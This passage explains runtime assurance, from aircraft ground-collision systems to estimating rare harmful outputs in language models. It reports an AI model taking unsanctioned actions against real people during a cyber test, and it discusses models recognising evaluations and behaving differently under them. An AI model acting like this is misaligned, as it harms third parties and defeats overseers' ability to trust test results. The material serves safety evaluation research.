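A module that cannot read the command in advance must allow for the worst possible command, so at 2 metres per second it has to take over at 3.46 metres.

The proof of safety starts with the robot in a recoverable state. At every step, either the primary controller's command leads to another recoverable state, or the backup takes over and keeps the robot in one. The robot therefore never leaves the recoverable states, however bad the primary controller is. The result involves no sampling, ε or δ.

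The safety guarantee does depend on the model of the backup. On the wet floor, braking slows the robot by only 0.625 metres per second every second, so stopping from 2 metres per second takes 3.2 metres. If the primary controller holds that speed, the backup takes over between 3.0 and 3.2 metres from the wall, and the robot hits the wall.

For more complicated systems, there may be no known formula for the recoverable states. The computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from a given state and check that it breaks no rule and ends somewhere the system can safely remain. Hobbs and colleagues note that a simulation checked only at separate moments can miss a violation in between, and that longer predictions are more vulnerable to errors. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by computing a reachable set instead of a single path, as in the overtaking case.

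### How an F-16 avoids the ground

Hard turns can make a fighter pilot lose consciousness or become disoriented, and the undamaged aircraft may then fly into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

According to Edwards Air Force Base, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain profile built from stored elevation data. In this manoeuvre, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, including a safety buffer, the system performs the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

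A simplified calculation shows how much height this takes. Suppose an F-16 is diving towards flat ground at an angle of 30 degrees and a constant 400 knots, or 675 feet per second. If rolling level takes one second, the aircraft loses 338 feet in that time. Pulling out of a dive at angle γ, with a pull of n times gravity, then takes

(V²/g) · ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1)) feet,

which is 467 feet for n = 5. The system must therefore act at least 805 feet above the ground.

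Acting much earlier would also be a mistake. The designers' requirements, in order of priority, were "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection.

In a 1995 study of what counts as interference, pilots dived towards the ground and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft loses 506 feet of altitude in that time. The system therefore has to act between about 805 and 1,310 feet, by which point an alert pilot would already have reacted.

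Auto GCAS also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was calling over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

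The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install it on its own F-16s, and the US Navy plans to install it on two types of aircraft, Aviation Week reports.

These rescues are strong evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but we can't calculate a success rate from them, because a list of saves leaves out failures. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Even 12 successes in 12 independent emergencies would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 78%, so the 98% figure has to rest on other evidence.

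### Machine-learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force uses to test experimental flight controls. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began letting machine-learned controllers fly it. DARPA (2023) names four organisations that supplied the controllers. In 2023, the aircraft fought mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots, coming as close as 2,000 feet, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024).

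The main protection was a set of "safety trips" from the late 1990s, which the Air Force left unchanged. According to The Air Current, they monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called the learned controllers "completely unproven robots" but rated every flight test as low risk because of the trips.

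The Air Force was therefore relying on the trips, the safety pilots and careful planning, not on a proof about the neural networks. A hazard analysis for a similar flight test, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), lists some of the usual conditions. Engineers plan every flight scenario in advance and test it in simulation, the aircraft stays between fixed altitudes, and nobody acts as an adversary.

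The controllers beat human pilots in simulated fights, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The team added these rules before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

Kohler says the safety pilots never had to disconnect the learned controllers during the dogfights. This is weak evidence about the controllers themselves. Twenty-one flights without an intervention would support only the claim that fewer than 13% of flights need one, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes the software stayed the same, but the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 test flights. Kohler also does not count automatic trips, which are separate from pilot interventions.

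A safety trip ends the test, so researchers have also tried a gentler method on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup's command, where λ = e^(−β · max(0, h)).

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The number h is roughly the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began that turn now, and β sets how late the backup gains influence. With β = 1, the backup's share is 5% at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and 100% when no margin is left.

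Singletary and colleagues tested the filter in five flights in September 2024, with a human pilot trying to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and never crossed the boundary of its permitted area. The researchers report success at all 14 test points, but the aircraft exceeded its g-limits by fractions of a g. The filter limited the commanded load and modeled the actual load as following it with a simple lag, but the real aircraft overshot. The researchers say that the assurance depends on the model.

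These flights did not test the filter with a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a safety filter with a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

In April 2026, a learned controller guided the X-62A through 27 interceptions of a real aircraft using a live infrared sensor, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). A parallel programme tested rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. By July, an otherwise standard F-16 had flown with a switch that lets the pilot change between human and AI control, according to *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026).

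### The guarantee, the standard and the regulators

A Simplex design guarantees that the system will always satisfy the properties its monitor checks, provided that four conditions hold. The system must start in a recoverable state, the sensors must report the true state, and the monitor and backup must run correctly and on time. The real vehicle must also respond to the backup as the model predicts.

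The guarantee does not cover other properties or every kind of fault. Auto GCAS does not check for other aircraft, so it could pull up into one. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all the parts run on one computer and it crashes, the backup stops too.

In 2017, ASTM International published F3269, the first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft. A second edition followed in 2021. F3269 uses the Simplex idea of thoroughly verifying the monitor, switch and backup so that the complex controller does not have to meet the usual standard. It also allows several backups, each for a different danger. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the second edition allows filters that adjust commands instead of switching controllers.

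Following F3269 does not by itself get an aircraft approved, because a regulator such as the FAA must still decide whether the evidence for that particular aircraft is sufficient. Hobbs and colleagues describe Simplex as a "near-term certification path", not an established one. The F-16 and X-62A are limited precedents because the Air Force approves its own aircraft and both aircraft carry a pilot.

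Runtime assurance can also bring aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours closer to what tests can show. The failure rate is

(rescues needed per hour) × (chance that a rescue fails).

If the primary controller needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, no more than one rescue in a million may fail. Showing this by testing would take about 3 million successful rescues. If the controller needs rescuing only once in 100,000 hours, about 30,000 would be enough, which is feasible in a simulator. This is one reason Hobbs and colleagues say runtime assurance should not replace confidence in the primary controller.

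### When the monitor's sensors are wrong

Tests with working sensors can make the chance of a failed rescue look too low, because a faulty sensor may both cause the primary controller's mistake and hide it from the monitor. Suppose the delivery robot's sensor overstates distances by half a metre. At 2 metres per second, the backup takes over between 2.5 and 2.7 metres from the wall, and the robot stops at most 0.2 metres from it.

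Engineers who know the largest possible error can subtract it from every reading, so the system switches to the backup earlier. If they get that limit from conformal prediction, as for the taxiing aircraft, the guarantee for the whole system holds only with a certain probability.

A monitor with bad data can also cause an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that leads Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the systems it relies on and does not act if it detects a failure. That prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection.

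### When there is nowhere safe to stop

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop and wait like a robot on the ground, so one possible backup is to fly in circles. At 400 knots and a bank angle of 60 degrees, a level circle is about 16,000 feet across, and the monitor has to make sure that much airspace is clear. The circle is safe only until the aircraft runs out of fuel or something else flies into its path.

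Two backups can also conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, the decision module may give priority to avoiding the ground and let the aircraft cross the boundary. A combined system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that such a system takes much more time and money to develop.

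*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for cases where nobody can verify the backup in advance. It checks the backup's plans during operation. At each step, the backup proposes a complete plan for reaching safety. The system accepts the primary controller's next command only if the command followed by that plan is safe. Otherwise, it carries out the last plan that passed. In simulations of groups of F-16s, this provably prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The method doesn't require trust in the backup, but it still needs an accurate model and at least one safe plan at the start.

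### When control keeps switching

Near the edge of the recoverable states, the system may alternate rapidly between the two controllers, a behavior engineers call *chatter*. The backup slows the robot slightly, the primary controller speeds it up again, and the cycle repeats. The safety proof still holds, but chatter can wear out brakes and make passengers uncomfortable.

One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the system meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for instance, continues its recovery until the aircraft is clear of the ground. This reduces switching but keeps the primary controller disengaged for longer.

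Another remedy is to adjust commands gradually, though engineers disagree about how well this works. Hobbs and colleagues say filters that choose the closest safe command eliminate chatter, while Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chatter as a drawback of safety filters. The X-62A's blending filter did not fully prevent the problem, and the aircraft bobbed up and down near its altitude limits while the pilot pushed against them. Giving the backup more influence would have reduced this, but the researchers wanted the pilot to keep some control.

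### Monitors that work from samples

All these designs need a model of the backup. If no model is available, a *statistical monitor* can estimate from sampled behaviour whether a run breaks a rule.

In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems*, Ghosh and André apply this idea to logs with noisy or missing records. A drone's log might give its position only every ten seconds, to within a metre, so the drone could have entered a forbidden area between two records. Their program simulates random flights and keeps those that pass through every recorded range. If one of these flights enters the forbidden area, the program reports it. If K in a row stay out, the program concludes that a random flight matching the log is safe with probability at least c.

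To choose K, Ghosh and André treat all values of that probability as equally likely beforehand. After K safe flights, the chance that the true value is below c is then c^(K+1). They require odds of 100,000 to 1 against this:

(1 − c^(K+1)) / c^(K+1) ≥ 100,000.

For c = 0.99, K is 1,145. Ghosh and André call the ratio in their test a Bayes factor, but it is the odds after seeing the data. Their test is therefore stricter than a true Bayes factor test with the same threshold, which would require only 688 flights.

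The method needs no equations, but it needs a simulator and an assumption about how likely each possible flight is. If strong gusts are more common than the simulator assumes, the 99% may be wrong. A reported violation shows only that an unsafe flight would fit the log, and the drone may have taken a safe path instead. Ghosh and André overstate this evidence when they treat the violation as a real run that confirms the system is unsafe.

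This program checks a log after the run, when it is too late to prevent an accident. A live monitor has to predict what will happen next. It can simulate many possible continuations from the current state, or learn from past runs to forecast the robustness score over the next few seconds. The time available limits how many continuations it can simulate. For ε = 0.001, the zero-failure bound requires 2,995 continuations, all of them safe, and the monitor may have only a fraction of a second to run them.

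A live monitor can fail to raise an alarm for a violation (a *missed detection*) or raise one when there is no violation (a *false alarm*). Suppose one flight in 10,000 is heading for a violation, and the monitor detects 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of safe flights. In a million flights, it will catch 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real, so pilots may well turn the monitor off.

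A figure such as "95% reliable" can hide this problem. If it means that the monitor misses a violation in at most 5% of all flights, a monitor that never raises an alarm also qualifies, because only 0.01% of flights are dangerous. Engineers who want to catch 95% of violations have to measure the monitor on flights that end in a violation. Conformal prediction needs at least 19 such flights, which the engineers may not have if the failure is rare.

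## Language-model agents: rare behaviour and systems that recognise tests

Engineers could protect the F-16 at run time because it had limits they could write down and a recovery manoeuvre. A *language-model agent*, which is a language model whose text can run programs, send emails or spend money, usually has neither. The model generates text by calculating a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and repeating.

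Researchers have not agreed on what the state of a language-model agent is. The delivery robot's state was two numbers, but an agent's next action can depend on everything it has read and on every computer or person it can reach. The agent also has far too many weights to analyse, so it is a black box even to its developers.

The specification is usually an ordinary sentence, such as "do not help anyone build a weapon". Testers apply it to thousands of answers using a *judge*, often a second language model, so the resulting figures measure what the judge flags. As with runtime monitors, false alarms can far outnumber real cases when the behaviour is rare.

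The environment is also open, because users make requests that nobody anticipated and attackers reword a refused request until it works. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Failures too rare for a test

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million uses. A test of 1,000 runs has a 0.01% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses will produce about 100 cases. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in ten million takes about 30 million runs in which the behaviour never occurs.

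Chance enters twice, in which prompt arrives and in which answer the model generates. Many safety tests use a wide range of prompts but draw only one or a few answers to each. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models that developers had trained to refuse them, and counted the requests that led to at least one harmful answer:

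| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Errors by the judge could explain some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers 63% of the time. But Olmo's figure was only 17.9%, so if the judge is about equally accurate for all five models, it wrongly flags at most one answer in 50,000, and most of the answers it flagged from the first three models are harmful.

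### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use tests in which nothing went wrong to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. Their method relies on the *elicitation probability* of a prompt, which is the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that both led to refusals can differ greatly in this respect. The forecast takes five steps:

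1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, from the model's token probabilities or by drawing many answers.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Among m prompts, the i-th highest represents a level that about i prompts in m reach.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
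5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. This gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts, which converts back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On the fitted line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. It is therefore 6.1 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for the worst of 100,000, where p is about 1 in 60. A developer who saw nothing worse than 1 in 10,000 during testing would thus have reason to expect a much more effective prompt among 100,000.

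Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking how to make one of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

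The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Larger tests gave more accurate forecasts. With 900 prompts and a deployment of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, because that takes a single calculation. In a smaller experiment with complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. The researchers also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. They caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in more open-ended situations.

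The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but it can fail even when they do. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A set of 1,000 test prompts has a 90% chance of including none, but 100,000 deployment prompts will include about ten. If the test prompts include none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a systematic error of this kind in practice. They used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They point out that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can do well.

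One approach fine-tunes the model instead of improving the forecaster. The training program repeatedly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large mock deployment, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. The training can only correct for rare prompts that resemble some in the large set, so it doesn't help with kinds of attack nobody has collected.

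### Estimating from the network's internals

Developers can also use the network's internal values. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the simplest form of the problem, which is to estimate how often a model outputs a particular token when the prompt is a string of independently drawn random tokens and the model always returns its most likely next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

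Two of the methods used importance sampling, favouring prompts that made the target token more likely. A third, *quadratic logit decomposition*, doesn't need to find a single prompt that produces the token. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record its *activations*, the list of numbers from which it calculates the final token scores.
2. Choose a direction that pushes the activations towards the target token, and split each recorded list into a part along that direction and a remainder.
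3. Combine every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.
4. Report the share of artificial samples that would produce the target token.

Suppose the model outputs the token only when both parts are unusually high, and each part is high in one prompt in 10,000. The real sample then contains about seven prompts with each part high, but probably none with both. Both are high in about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million.

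This is correct only if the two parts are independent. The method ensures that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If high values of the two parts coincide ten times as often as they would if independent, the true probability is one in ten million. The 65,536 real runs would almost certainly not reveal the error, because the chance that both parts are high in even one of them is 0.7%.

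Importance sampling performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still think methods that use activations could be useful, because importance sampling depends on finding prompts that trigger the behaviour. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find a prompt that led to a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Similarly, an attacker could train a model to respond to a secret password that no search would find.

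The models had only one, two or four layers, and a single unwanted token would be easy to filter out anyway. As Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's raw estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

Parulekar and Liu avoid the adjustment and apply multilevel splitting to the activations, moving towards the target token in stages. The method samples from a distribution fitted to real activations, so its accuracy is limited by the quality of the fit. It usually scored better than quadratic logit decomposition when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, so it could score better when underestimates were penalised more heavily. Wu and Hilton's score does this, with a penalty of 6.7 points for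 an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

### Larger models and complete answers

Other methods from 2026 work on larger models and whole answers. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, calculated from the average difference between harmful and harmless examples. The altered model produces harmful answers far more often, and they correct for this with importance weights.

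These weights become unstable for long answers because each is a product over all the tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% at every token in the same direction, the differences compound to a factor of about 17,000 in the weight after 200 tokens. The researchers therefore had the unsafe model write only the beginning of each answer and the original model write the rest. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers drawn from the original model alone would usually contain no examples of the behaviour.

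They also found that innocuous changes to the wording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to similar prompts.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also reweights answers from an altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model and devote more computation to partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead varies the prompts, concentrating on regions where failures cluster. It mixes in some prompts from the original distribution, which stops any single failure from dominating the estimate. If a tenth of the prompts come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10. But a kind of failure outside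 the favoured regions will appear at only a tenth of its natural rate, so the method can still miss it.

All of these methods need access to the model's weights or token probabilities, except those that search over prompts alone. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's answers. It converts random numbers into strings of tokens, sends these to the model under test, and uses multilevel splitting to move towards prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive answers. As few as 200 queries gave an estimate, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimated probabilities depend heavily on how the method turns random numbers into prompts. The researchers describe them as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence", and they are useful for comparing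 models on the same prompts.

### What the confidence bounds cover

Some recent work gives bounds with a stated confidence, mostly by applying the Clopper–Pearson interval.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely a model is to answer one fixed prompt harmfully. Their second calculation needs no sampling. Every possible answer is a path through a tree of tokens, and the model supplies the probability of each branch. A program explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The true probability of a harmful answer is at least this sum, even if the program chose its branches poorly.

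For one bomb-making request to a small Llama model, a budget of 1,000 tokens was enough to sample about 70 ordinary answers. None was harmful, which gave a 95% interval of 0 to 5% for the probability of a harmful answer. With the same budget, the tree search showed that this probability was at least four in ten million. The true value could lie anywhere between four in ten million and 5%, a range of five orders of magnitude. The lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. The test also used a crude definition of harm, counting any answer that contained a word from a short list.

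*AgentAssay* (2026) and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) count an agent's successes in repeated tasks, while *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) counts the attacks that a filter misses. Each bound covers only the source of randomness that the researchers sampled:

| Source | What varies between runs | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | The model's answers to one prompt | The chance of a harmful answer to that prompt |
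| *AgentAssay* | An agent's attempts at one scenario | The chance of passing an agent that is below the required success rate |
| *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* | Independent tasks from one distribution | How low the agent's success rate on such tasks could be |
| *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* | Attacks from one distribution | The share of such attacks that the filter misses |

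The proof in *AgentAssay* uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, but the tool normally uses the Wilson interval, whose actual coverage can fall below the stated level. In the filter study, the certification examples also help select the best instructions for the filter, which raises the problem of choosing after seeing the data. If a filter misses none of 500 attacks, the upper bound on its miss rate at 95% confidence is 0.60%. If the engineers picked it from 20 candidates using the same attacks, they should divide the 5% allowed error among all 20, which raises the bound to 1.19%.

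Even a correct bound for the filter does not apply to attackers who study it and adapt each prompt to make it fail, because their prompts don't come from the tested distribution.

### When the system recognises the test

A model that behaves well only during tests can pass any number of them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure comes from tests by AISI, a government body that tests new models before release.

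A model responds only to its input, so it could not tell a test from real use if test inputs came from exactly the same distribution as operating inputs. If a model correctly recognises tests, the two distributions must differ in a way the model can detect. In the terms of conformal prediction, test runs and real runs are then not exchangeable.

The 96% alone doesn't settle how much this matters. A model that was equally suspicious in real use would behave the same way in both. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test and s′ the share in real use. Let r be its violation rate when suspicious and u its rate otherwise. Then

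violation rate in tests = s · r + (1 − s) · u

violation rate in use = s′ · r + (1 − s′) · u.

Suppose s is 0.96, s′ is 0.1, r is zero and u is one in 1,000. The violation rate is then 0.004% in tests and 0.09% in use. There is a 67% chance that 10,000 test runs contain no violations, in which case the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.03%. The rate in use is three times that, and more tests of the same kind would make the bound more misleading.

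A tester could look only at the 400 or so runs in which the model did not recognise the test. If all of those were clean, u would be at most 0.75% with 95% confidence. But the tester has to identify those runs, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. These runs may also be atypical, for instance because they contain the simplest tasks.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that developers should report how recognition changes behaviour, not just how often it occurs. Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

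The direction is not obvious. In July 2026, AISI asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The 95% interval for that rate is 10% to 36%.

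*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Believing it was in a test may therefore have made its behaviour worse. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, and it would be wrong to dismiss the attacks just because the model thought nobody was real.

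Newer models behaved better in the same situation. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More runs of the same test can't show which explanation is right, because both predict good results.

One remedy is to make tests look like real use. Eshra and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that measures behaviour in contexts resembling deployment, but the method loses precision when failures are very rare. Wu and Hilton suggest an artificial distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. Testers could then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour under that distribution, even if the model behaves badly only on inputs that look real. They would have to estimate probabilities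 for events far rarer and far more complex than current methods can handle.

### What evaluators conclude

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out an assurance case for its models. It argues, among other things, that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment. It lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

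Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had proved reliable. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

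Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did not. Their conclusion holds only while the model's capabilities stay limited, so each more capable model needs a new argument.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests that companies report. Auditors can check a claim only if it is precise enough to be true or false.

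### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to return to proofs from a model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose AI systems with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". Their proposal has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world;
- a *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
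- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, in a form that others can check.

The guarantee can be an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than an absolute assurance, and the world model can include uncertainty about its own correctness. A large model can write a plan or a small controller together with a proof, and a simple program can check the proof before anything runs, so nobody has to prove a theorem about billions of weights. Because the proof is about the plan or controller itself, it no longer matters whether the model recognised a test when writing it.

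Critics object that no adequate world model exists. Dickson makes this case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), using the example of a machine that makes DNA. To prove that none of its products could hurt anyone, engineers would need a model of human biology far beyond any that exists. Software agents raise the same problem. If an agent must never reveal a company's secrets, the world model has to include what every recipient already knows, because a reader could work out a secret by combining two harmless-looking emails.

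Errors in the world model are also more dangerous when an AI searches for plans. A human engineer has no particular reason to find a plan that depends on a mistake in the model, but a program searching for the best-scoring plan that passes the verifier may be more likely to find such plans, because the mistake makes them look better than they are.

One reply is to prove something narrower, such as that the DNA machine refuses every sequence an authorised laboratory has not signed. That proof requires a model of the machine and its software but not of the human body. The people who sign must then answer the biological question, and they can make mistakes. Another reply is to use conservative ranges instead of exact predictions, as the delivery robot's model does for braking strength.

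In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work with many theories of the world. Each theory starts with a weight, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data. If the true theory starts with weight w, the probability that its weight ever falls below δ · w is at most δ. A cautious system can therefore reject any action that looks too dangerous under some theory with a weight of at least δ · w. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it has to consider every theory with a weight of at least 0.0005.

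This bound doesn't require independent data, so it applies even when the system's actions influence what it observes. But it holds only if the true theory is on the list. With a long list, almost any action will lead to disaster according to at least one theory, so the system may end up doing nothing.

Since 2024, the verifier has advanced much more than the world model. AI agents can now write proofs far faster than people can, as the work on the xv6 kernel and the inspection drone showed. The kernel is software, whose behaviour has an exact description, and for the drone, the engineers assumed the sensor limits. Neither case required a model of what people will do with an agent's output, and nobody has a world model that covers an agent with open access to the internet.

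### Enforcing rules on actions

Rule enforcement needs far less of a world model. A small program checks every action the agent tries to take through its tools before the action takes effect. Like the Simplex architecture, this approach leaves the complex part, here the agent, unverified. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, whenever an agent tries to delete a file, the program checks whether the file is outside the project folder and, if so, stops and asks the user.

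If every action passes through the checker and the checker works correctly, the agent can't carry out an action that the rules forbid. This holds for every prompt, with no ε or δ, whether or not the model recognises a test.

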